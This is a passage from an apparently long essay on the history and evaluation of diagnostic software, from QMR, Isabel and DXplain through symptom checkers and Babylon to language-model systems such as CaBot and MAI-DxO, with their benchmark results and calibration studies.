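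Everyone worked on each case first without the program and then with it. No one reconsidered a case without the program, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the case a second time. In earlier tests of such programs, people spent about eight minutes on a case before turning to the program and about 22 minutes after. At that rate, one additional correct diagnosis took about 17 consultations and six hours of doctors' time.

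QMR helped about twice as much as Iliad. Homer Warner's group in Utah had built Iliad, which was Bayesian, like his 1961 heart program. Iliad estimated a probability for each disease, while QMR used INTERNIST-I's five-point scales. QMR's larger effect is weak evidence against using probabilities, because the programs also differed in their medical knowledge and screens, and Iliad covered 920 diseases to QMR's 623.

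Elkin, Schlegel and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made a cleaner comparison of specificities and evoking strengths. They had 469 patients with knee pain answer 26 questions on a website, and specialists agreed on each patient's diagnosis. Two orthopaedic surgeons gave every finding a sensitivity, a specificity and an evoking strength for each disease. The program then ranked the diseases by likelihood ratio, once using the specificities and once using the evoking strengths instead. With specificities, it ranked the right diagnosis first more often, by 4 to 7 percentage points, and in the top three more often, by 8 to 12.6 points. There was no difference in how often the right diagnosis was in the top five.

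The surgeons also found specificities easier to supply. The test was a little unfair to evoking strength because it put the measure in a likelihood ratio, which QMR and DXplain did not do. But it suggests that the weighting method matters when a program has to choose one diagnosis, for example to send a patient to the right surgeon, and matters little when a doctor reads a short list.

### Isabel's short reminders

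Isabel, a British program for children's doctors, did not rank the diagnoses it suggested. Jason and Charlotte Maude started the project after doctors failed to recognise a dangerous complication of chickenpox in their daughter Isabel. Its designers thought that doctors seldom face truly puzzling cases and make most of their errors by overlooking a possibility in everyday work under pressure. They wanted a program quick enough to use with any patient.

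A doctor using Isabel types a few words in ordinary language, such as the child's symptoms and test results. The program compares them with written descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases, using a thesaurus to translate medical slang, and lists ten diagnoses without ranking them by probability. Nobody has to assign a number to each finding for each disease. In a first test, Isabel's suggestions included the final diagnosis in 95% of 199 cases, but one of the developers had entered the findings.

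In 2002, Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues tested Isabel on 76 paediatricians and medical students, a study reported in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*. Each participant received 12 written cases from an emergency department, some easy and some hard. Two consultants had decided which diagnoses it would be unsafe to leave out. For a child who probably had a cold, for example, the doctor also had to consider meningitis. Before seeing Isabel's list, participants left out at least one such diagnosis in an average of 5.5 of the 12 cases. Afterwards, the average was 5.0. Isabel prompted them to add an important diagnosis in one case out of eight, and an important test in one out of ten.

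The gain from Isabel was small, but using the program took a median of only one minute per case. Participants could not reread the case after seeing the suggestions, which limits how much of the improvement could have come from reconsidering it. Some were already regular users, though, and some ignored relevant suggestions, perhaps because Isabel did little to explain them. When the results appeared in 2006, three of the investigators held stock options in the company that by then sold the program.

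### Why doctors seldom used them

*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review, pooled the results of 36 articles on diagnostic programs. The programs listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases, though the figure varied from 25% to 98% between studies. Doctors' diagnoses improved slightly when they consulted a program. Only three of the articles described doctors using one while caring for the patient, and six of the eleven programs were no longer on sale.

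Entering the data took too long. In 1993 Szolovits and Pauker identified the need to retype a patient's findings for each program as a problem, and this often took more than 15 minutes. Riches and colleagues report average times of 22 minutes for Meditel, 30 for DXplain and as much as four hours for QMR, compared with a few minutes or less for Isabel. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients typed their history into a chat program that used a language model, and the doctor received a summary, which removed some of this work.

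Reading the output also took time. QMR and Meditel typically listed more than 40 diagnoses, and the right one was often well down the list. In 1997 a family doctor tried QMR, which cost $495, for several weeks and found few occasions to use it. Gaspar and Ebell (1997) reported in *Software Reviews* that most of its suggestions were so obscure that the doctor had never seen them in 14 years of practice. QMR's knowledge base covered adult internal medicine and left out common skin, joint and gynaecological problems, which made it poorly suited to a family doctor's patients.

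Many doctors did not know when they needed help. Hoffer cited a 2013 experiment in which doctors diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence out of ten. They were right on 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the hard ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Practice does not necessarily correct this. Eta Berner, who led the 1994 comparison, told the magazine Scienceline that doctors can make a wrong diagnosis, treat the patient successfully and never learn of the mistake.

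Solving other problems with diagnostic programs did not lead most doctors to use them regularly. Isabel was quick and gave short lists, but only 7.9% of doctors with free access to it reported using it more than once a week. The doctors Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in 1980 most wanted programs to explain their advice. DXplain and QMR both did so, and most doctors still did not use them.

Programs also took effort to learn. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, Miller's team gave free copies of QMR to doctors who attended three half-day sessions. They found that a one-hour lecture was useless even for very capable clinicians. Doctors expected functions that QMR lacked and were unaware of some that it had, and only those who worked through their own problems beside an experienced user kept using it. Miller suspects that the company that later sold QMR did not provide such training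 and that sales faltered as a result.

Maintaining the medical knowledge was expensive, and nobody was keen to pay for it. A student or doctor writing a QMR profile read 50 to 250 articles over two to four weeks and included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it. Six hundred profiles at three weeks each come to about 35 years of work, and revisions brought the total to about 50. Between 1% and 3% of a typical profile changed each year. The team also kept about 2,000 test cases and reran the textbook ones every few years to check that corrections had not caused new errors.

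The amount of work required also defeated CADUCEUS, Pople's more detailed successor to INTERNIST-I. Myers said that he had already spent ten years on INTERNIST-I and did not have another hundred left. Research agencies fund new ideas but seldom maintenance, so QMR went to a company in 1990, and by 2010 it was no longer on sale. DXplain survived with support from a hospital and annual licence fees from other institutions.

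Hospitals would have had more reason to pay if patients had clearly done better. Hoffer pointed to a Mayo Clinic study in which patients of residents who used DXplain on difficult cases went home about half a day earlier, saving about $1,200 per patient. Riches and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, report lower costs but no difference in length of stay. The study did not assign patients at random, so even the lower costs may have had another cause.

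### Alerts in the hospital record

Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, thought it misleading to repeat that no diagnostic system was in widespread use, because simple ones had become common. For example, many electrocardiograph machines already printed an interpretation of the heart tracing.

Warner's group had also built HELP, a hospital information system in Salt Lake City that contained medical rules. When a new laboratory result arrived, the system checked it against the rules and could warn the staff. In Indianapolis, Clement McDonald showed in 1976 that nine doctors acted on 51% of the events that called for a response when a computer reminded them, and on 22% when it did not.

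Most alerts are categorical rules with two or three conditions, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes a drug that reacts badly with another one the patient takes. The facts are already coded in the record, so nobody has to retype them, and the warning appears as the doctor makes the decision, even if the doctor suspects nothing. A differential diagnosis, however, needs the history and the examination, which doctors mostly write as free text. Under American law, the government also encouraged these alerts from 2011 by paying doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, on condition that the records could check for drug interactions.

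A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were irrelevant to the patient. Doctors had also complained about irrelevant entries in QMR's long lists, but they could choose not to open QMR.

Inaccurate alerts can also become widely used. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, included a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Hospitals adopted it because it came with the record software they already had, whereas DXplain had decades of published tests but needed a separate login.

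### Symptom checkers for patients

From the 2000s, companies and health services offered programs directly to patients. These programs, called symptom checkers, ask about the complaint and give possible diagnoses, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. The user has no medical training, cannot report most signs or test results, and has nobody to filter the suggestions. This makes the task harder than DXplain's, but the patient does not have to be persuaded to use the program.

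In the *BMJ* in 2015, Hannah Semigran and colleagues published the first large audit of symptom checkers. They tested 23 free ones on 45 written cases. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third needed a doctor but not urgently, and a third needed only care at home. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and among the first 20 in 58%. In a later comparison on the same cases, doctors put the right diagnosis first 72% of the time.

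Triage advice matters more to most patients than the name of the disease, and the checkers gave the right advice in 57% of the evaluations. They were right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-urgent cases and 33% of cases that needed only care at home. Most of their mistakes were overcautious, and some checkers never recommended staying at home. This bias is sensible for a program that cannot examine patients, but it sends people to clinics unnecessarily. Despite this caution, the checkers told patients to wait in the 20% of emergencies they misjudged.

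The audit probably overstated the checkers' accuracy, because the researchers entered the findings themselves from tidy written cases, while a patient may describe the wrong symptom or leave out the important one. Malte Schmieding and colleagues repeated the triage test with 22 checkers in 2020 and found a median accuracy of 56%, compared with 59% five years earlier.

### The dispute over Babylon

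In June 2018 Babylon, whose researchers later proposed the counterfactual ranking of diseases, announced at an event in London that its program had scored 81% on questions like those in the diagnostic part of the exam that British general practitioners must pass. The average pass mark over the previous five years had been 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that the questions came from published revision material and that answering them was a small part of a general practitioner's work.

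Babylon also released a comparison with seven doctors on 100 written cases, in which other doctors played the patients. The program listed the right disease in 80% of cases, and the doctors listed it in 84% on average. Judges considered the program's triage advice safe in 97% of cases and the doctors' advice safe in 93%. The company described its program as comparable to human doctors in diagnosis and, on average, safer in triage.

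Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong disputed this in *The Lancet* that November. They pointed out that doctors, not members of the public, had entered the symptoms, and that Babylon had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The comparison included so few doctors that one who did badly was enough to skew the result in the program's favour. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the program would outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and that the program might do much worse.

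David Watkins, a cancer specialist, had meanwhile been testing the chatbot and posting its failures online under a pseudonym. Some involved typical signs of a heart attack. In 2020 Babylon publicly called him a troll and stated that he had run about 2,400 tests and complained about fewer than 100, and that its staff had found a genuine error in 20, which is under 1% of the tests. Neither the complaints nor the confirmed errors give the error rate for patients, because Watkins was looking for faults, which would raise the rate, and Babylon was judging its own program, which could lower it.

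Britain's medical device regulator told Watkins in a letter at the end of 2020 that it shared the concerns. Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021 and collapsed in 2023.

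## Language models on difficult cases, 2023 to 2026

Doctors began trying general-purpose language models on hard cases in 2023, the year Babylon collapsed. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and within months researchers were giving it clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same kind of teaching case that Miller and colleagues had used to test INTERNIST-I.

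### How a language model produces a differential

Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text that includes medical articles and case reports. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, and whatever the model has learned about disease is spread across those numbers rather than stored in a table of diseases and findings. The developers then train it further to follow instructions. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, also write out long reasoning before they answer.

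To get a differential, a doctor describes the case in ordinary prose and asks the model for, say, ten possible diagnoses in order. The model calculates a probability for every word that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the list is complete. If the patient has a fever, a new heart murmur and bacteria in the blood, "endocarditis" is a very likely next word, because many texts mention those findings and that diagnosis together. These probabilities apply to words, and the model has no stated prior for endocarditis or figure for how often the disease causes a murmur.

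A doctor can paste the notes into a language model. Earlier programs required doctors to enter each finding in the program's own vocabulary, and this work discouraged doctors from using them. A language model also doesn't need an editor to score the findings of each disease, and it can suggest diseases or use findings that no editor thought to include.

Language models also have faults that the older programs did not. They can write false statements as fluently as true ones. For example, they may mention a test result that is not in the case or support a diagnosis with an article that does not exist. Their answers can change when the doctor words the request differently. Even the same request can produce a different list the next time, because the program usually chooses among likely words partly at random. Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no separate rules that a specialist could find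 and correct.

### GPT-4 and AMIE

Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) reported the first well-known test in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 39% of 70 CPC cases and somewhere on its list in 64%. INTERNIST-I scored 58% in 1982 by a stricter standard, but its test included only cases that its knowledge base covered, while GPT-4's test had no such restriction.

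Google tested one of its own models on 302 CPC cases. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, reported that the model's ten suggestions included the right diagnosis in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for doctors working without help and 52% for doctors who used the model.

In these tests somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, whereas Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had to collect the history itself. In a study that *Nature* published in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and held typed conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria. Typing suited the program better than the doctors, who normally see and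 hear their patients. Google has since tried AMIE in a real clinic.

### A benchmark from a century of cases

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built CPC-Bench to test more than the final answer. They turned 7,102 CPCs published between 1923 and 2025 into 47,648 questions in ten tasks. In five of the tasks, the model lists ten diagnoses, plans the next test, gives the evidence for and against each candidate disease, answers multiple-choice questions about the case, or finds the article that supports a medical claim. Three tasks use images. In the other two, the model receives the case in stages or without its normal findings.

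The team also built CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, who introduced the CPCs in the journal in 1923. CaBot gives o3 two similar published cases as examples of how an expert writes, and lets it search 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times before it gives a differential diagnosis. In 2025 the journal printed one of CaBot's diagnoses, the first by an AI system in the series.

| | CaBot | o3 alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
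|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with text only | 81% | 76% | 76% |
| Tasks with images | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| Right article among ten suggestions | 54% | 27% | 44% |

The models were weakest at finding sources and reading images. Without a search tool, o3 failed to name the right article in nearly three-quarters of attempts. The score does not distinguish real but unsuitable articles from invented ones, but a doctor who checked either kind of reference would not find support for the claim. Search doubled o3's score, but almost half the claims still lacked the right source.

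With images, CaBot scored 79% on skin conditions and 76% on tissue under the microscope, but only 58% in cardiology and between 58% and 67% in radiology. Most CPC texts include a radiologist's description of the scans. A model's success on these texts therefore depends partly on the radiologist's reading of the scans, just as Pathfinder's results depended on what the pathologist saw.

Removing the normal findings from a case lowered the share of correct first choices by only two or three percentage points. By contrast, absent findings changed the leading diagnosis in one of Warner's heart cases. The small effect may mean that CPC cases contain enough abnormal findings to settle the diagnosis, or that the models make little use of normal ones, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

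Buckley and colleagues also asked five internists to read differentials by CaBot and by the journal's expert discussants, without telling them which was which. The internists identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 attempts (26%), while random guessing would have been right about half the time. They mostly mistook CaBot's text for a doctor's, and one thought a doctor's text had "AI speech patterns". They also rated CaBot higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engaging the reader. The developers had told CaBot to copy the discussants' style and avoid bullet points, so the guessing test largely measured how well it copied that style. The quality ratings are better evidence, but they cover only 22 cases.

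A harder test used 72 doctors' referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unidentified illnesses. CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases, or 64%. However, in 46 of the 72 cases the network had only suggested a diagnosis from the records. Among the 26 patients whose disease it had established, CaBot named the disease or gene in 13. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In the 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named it in eight, or 31%, about half its overall rate. That is still a useful result for patients whose own doctors could not find a diagnosis.

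A language model, GPT-4.1, graded whether each differential in the benchmark contained the right diagnosis. It agreed with physicians on 86% of the 1,467 differentials that they had also graded. It graded all the models in the same way, but given its disagreement with physicians, small differences between the models' scores mean little.

### DXplain against two language models

Researchers at Mass General Brigham compared DXplain with two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 36 real cases. The cases were unpublished, so the language models could not have read the answers during training. The table shows how often each system listed the right diagnosis.

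| | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 58% | 39% |

DXplain came first both with and without laboratory results, but 36 cases are too few for much confidence. It led GPT-4 by three cases and Gemini by five with the results, and by five and six without them. The researchers also came from the laboratory that maintains DXplain. Even so, a program built on editors' judgments, with roots in the 1980s, at least roughly matched models trained on far more text.

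Both language models are now old, and newer ones have been tested on other cases. In a study published in *Science* in spring 2026, o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78% of 143 CPC cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the study and recommends treating such models as an aid until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. Progress is clearest on a Microsoft benchmark, where GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, solved 49% of the cases and o3, released a year later, solved 79% with the same instructions. A gain half that size on the 36 unpublished cases would have put GPT-4 ahead of DXplain, though only narrowly when the cases were given without laboratory results.

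### Right answers and weak lists

Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases, releasing the facts of each case in stages, as a doctor would learn them. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but much weaker on the differential, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

Rao and colleagues scored each model in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. They combined the results as the area of a polygon instead of an average. On a chart with five equally spaced axes, a model's accuracy in each area marks a point on one axis, and joining the points gives a five-sided figure. As a share of the largest possible figure, its area is

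(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

where r₁ to r₅ are the five accuracies. A model that scores 90% in four areas and 20% in the fifth has an average of 76%, but its area is only 56%, because the weak score enters two of the five products. This penalises a model that is good at everything except the differential. The measure has a drawback when a model is weak in two areas. With three scores of 90% and two of 20%, the area is 40% if the weak areas are next to each other on the chart and 31% if they are not, so the order of the axes affects the result.

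Results on CPC-Bench also suggest that language models are weak at the start of a case. Buckley and colleagues divided 377 cases into events, such as a clinic visit or hospital admission, and asked the models for a new differential after each one. After the first event, o3 had the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o 15.

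Some of this is unavoidable, because a rare disease may look the same as a common one after a single event. A good early differential can omit the eventual diagnosis, provided it includes the dangerous possibilities and suggests a sensible next step. Scoring against the final diagnosis cannot measure that, which is why the Isabel study asked consultants which diagnoses would be unsafe to omit. But Pople's point about ill-structured problems also applies. By the end of a published case, doctors have chosen the tests and the writer has chosen what to report, so the question is already much narrower.

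### Testing a model that has to ask

A sequential test requires the model to gather the findings itself. One of the earlier ones, *AgentClinic*, had a language model play a patient and allowed the model under test 20 questions or measurements before it had to diagnose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 62% of cases and GPT-4 in 52%. Three doctors averaged 54%, but their results varied so widely that the comparison is of little value.

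In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built a more demanding benchmark from 304 consecutive CPC cases published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences, such as a man's age, his fever and breathing trouble, and one blood result. It can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one final diagnosis.

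A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only when someone specifically requests it. It gives the result of a chest scan to someone who orders one, but turns down a vague request for "blood work". At first it answered "not available" when the published case did not include a test, which discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry and showed which ones the original doctors had not followed. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its responses found eight that might be inappropriate and none that gave away the diagnosis.

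These invented results may make testing more useful than it is in a hospital. Real tests sometimes mislead, because a healthy organ looks abnormal or a sample is contaminated. A result that a model writes to fit the case is less likely to mislead.

Another model, o3, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 on a scale that physicians wrote. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The physicians and o3 agreed well on 112 diagnoses, differing on only five. In four of those five, the physicians thought o3 had been too strict.

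Each visit costs $300, and consecutive questions count as a single visit until the user orders a test. Asking ten questions in a row therefore costs no more than asking one, which rewards a thorough history. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list.

### The simulated panel

The same team built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to do well on this test. The team included Eric Horvitz, who had helped build Pathfinder. They cite Pathfinder and Gorry and Barnett's sequential method as predecessors, and attribute the limited use of such systems to the difficulty of getting probabilities from experts. MAI-DxO gets its probabilities from a language model instead.

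MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first lists the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises them after every finding. The second chooses up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses. The third looks for contradictory evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or makes its diagnosis.

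The panel makes its diagnosis once it is certain enough, as PIP did, rather than calculating whether another test would be worthwhile, as Gorry's program did.

One case shows how the panel can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total of $795. A disease profile like INTERNIST's would have helped only if an editor had thought to list hand sanitiser.

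The table gives the main results. The 21 doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the programs worked on all 304.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

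Most of the accuracy came from o3. The panel without a budget added about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but combining several panels gave a clear gain. Weaker models benefited more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. These gains also measure how much a language model's accuracy depends on its instructions, since each model's medical knowledge stayed the same.

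For o3, the larger benefit was the saving of up to 70% on tests. Part of this saving reflects a weak comparison, because the models working alone were instructed to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. A sentence asking o3 to economise might have saved some of the money without any panel.

Removing the budget raised accuracy by two percentage points but added $2,339 to the cost of each case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying to diagnose a treatable cancer but not a harmless rash. Unlike Gorry's method, the Microsoft benchmark reports accuracy and cost separately and counts all mistakes alike. It also leaves out the pain, risk and delay that tests cause.

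### From the preprint to *Science*

Microsoft's announcement in June 2025 emphasised that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window and spent about 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because a search could have found the published answers. Doctors do not normally work under these conditions. The most accurate doctor was right in 41% of cases, twice the group's average.

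*Science* published a revised version on 22 October 2026, in which the doctors could use textbooks and the internet and MAI-DxO's lead was smaller. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, instead of four times. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83%. If both figures come from the same comparison, the doctors were right in at most about 41% of cases, so they may have done up to twice as well as those in the preprint. This suggests that a good part of the original gap came from the doctors' working conditions, though a twofold lead is still large.

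### Teaching cases and ordinary patients

Editors choose CPC cases because they are puzzling, and none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. This matters more for a program that is good at rare diseases. If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a program that wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the others produces about 100 false diagnoses for every real case, and its score on teaching cases would not reflect them.

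The version in *Science* partly addresses this objection. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a second set of cases from de-identified hospital records, and EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO was right in 80% of a separate set from an emergency department. These cases are closer to ordinary practice. But the records resemble discharge summaries, which doctors write with a diagnosis already in mind and can leave out whatever turned out not to matter.

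The o1 study in *Science* used records from earlier in the patient's stay. According to the researchers in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), o1 was given cases from a Boston emergency department at three points, from the first assessment to admission. It matched and often outperformed doctors, so the results on CPCs are hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of teaching cases. However, emergency patients are much sicker than most people who visit a family doctor, so the findings may not apply to primary care.

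### Had the models read the answers?

A language model's training text may include a published case and its diagnosis. The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but copies and discussions of them circulate, and developers do not publish complete lists of their training text. A model that had memorized a case would score well on it even if it could not diagnose a new patient.

Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of these appeared after the models' training had ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, and the programs in general tended to do better on the newer ones, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Buckley and colleagues also found similar scores before and after the models' training dates. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain much of these results. However, later models train on later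 text, so a case from 2025 that was new to o3 may not be new to its successors. Unpublished cases, like the 36 in the DXplain comparison, remain useful for testing longer.

### Which doctors should a program beat?

Even with books and the internet, the doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists working alone. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, who would order the biopsy. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) lists a comparison with specialists and evidence that the system is safe for patients among the things still to come.

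Nori and colleagues ask whether a program with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital. The answer depends on who would otherwise see the patient. A lone generalist is the right comparison for a clinic with no specialist within reach, and there MAI-DxO's advantage is large. For a teaching hospital, the better comparison is with the expert discussants, who found 81% of the major diagnoses in the INTERNIST-I test of 1982, though they worked from complete case presentations and did not have to decide what to ask.

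## Whether language models weigh evidence as probabilities

Language models now name the right disease in most of the journal's hard cases, but the scores do not show how they weigh the findings. Szolovits and Pauker's 1978 terms, "categorical" and "probabilistic", fit the models badly because they have no written rules and their probabilities apply to words. If a model gives "heart attack" a 40% chance of coming next and "myocardial infarction" a 35% chance, neither figure is an estimate of how likely the disease is, since both are names for the same disease. Both figures may also change if the sentence starts differently. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* distinguishes this next-word probability from pre-test probability.

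People who say a language model reasons probabilistically may mean that it states accurate probabilities when asked, or that it revises them by the right amount after a new finding. A stronger claim is that it reaches its diagnoses by combining probabilities internally. A model could do one of these things and not another, just as a doctor may rank diseases well but estimate their probabilities poorly.

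### Estimates before and after a test

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the five cases from Morgan and colleagues' survey of American clinicians. They ran each case 100 times because the model's answers vary. The table compares the median estimates in four of the cases with ranges from the scientific literature.

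| Case | Reference range | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before the test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after a positive result | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
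| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive result | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' before the test and after a negative result, partly because its answers varied less. After a positive result, it did better in two of the five cases, about as well in two, and worse in the urinary infection case. The question in that case described the patient as having an infection when he only had harmless bacteria in his urine, which some clinicians noticed but GPT-4 did not.

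In the heart case, GPT-4's median estimate rose from 3% to 69% after a positive result, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, while the reference ranges imply one of 2 or 3. The median also rose, to 5%, after a negative result, although a negative result from any useful test must lower the probability. For breast cancer, GPT-4's median of 8% after a positive result is within the reference range, but its pre-test estimate was at least three times too high and it gave the result too little weight, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

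The fifth case was the abstract question about a rare disease, which supplies all the figures needed and which most of the clinicians had got badly wrong. GPT-4's median answer was the correct 2%. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, but it had more trouble with the estimates that go into it, such as how common a disease is among patients like the one described. Its predecessor had more trouble with the arithmetic too. *ChatGPT and post-test probability* (Weisenthal, 2023) found that ChatGPT made more mistakes with Bayes' rule when the question was about Covid and a cough than when it used the letters A and B.

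Longer reasoning did little to improve the probability estimates. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an early version of the o1 study that *Science* later published, found that o1-preview's estimates were similar to GPT-4's on the same cases, except for the heart test, where they were closer to the reference range.

### Calibration in 2026

Five cases are too few to measure calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Diagnoses that a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance are right 80% of the time.

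*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models on 135 decisions from 62 cases. For each decision, the model assigned probabilities to four actions, including asking for clarification. The first column of figures shows how well each model chose the action. The second shows the average gap between its confidence in that choice and how often it was right.

| | Choice of action (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
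|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.564 | 0.241 |
| GPT Luna | 0.512 | 0.203 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 0.133 |
| Jev | 0.461 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.317 |

GPT Sol chose best, but its confidence was off by an average of 24 percentage points. A baseline that ignored the patient and always gave each action its share of an earlier set of cases had a calibration error of only 0.009, but it would be useless in a clinic. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what turned out to be right, so it reflects both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between patients. Lower scores are better. Jev had the best score, 0.610, a modest improvement on the baseline's 0.730 and the 0.750 that four equal probabilities would score. The test is small, and it covers decisions about what to do next, which may be easier or harder to calibrate than a list of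 ten diseases.

Doctors and patients often get probabilities in words. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 was very good at wording how likely an event was, with a calibration score of 0.96. Two versions of the open model Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70, and most other models scored lower. No model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain the likelihood itself was. A doctor might well treat a 30% risk based on ten earlier patients differently from one based on ten thousand, but would have trouble telling from the models' wording which one it was.

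### Changing an estimate when a finding arrives

In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues tested how language models revise their judgments when given new evidence. They used 750 script concordance questions, a format medical schools have used for decades. Each question describes a patient, adds a new fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. The study compared four models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors.

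The published version (2025) covered ten models. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents. They too often answered that a fact greatly changed the likelihood, and they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*.

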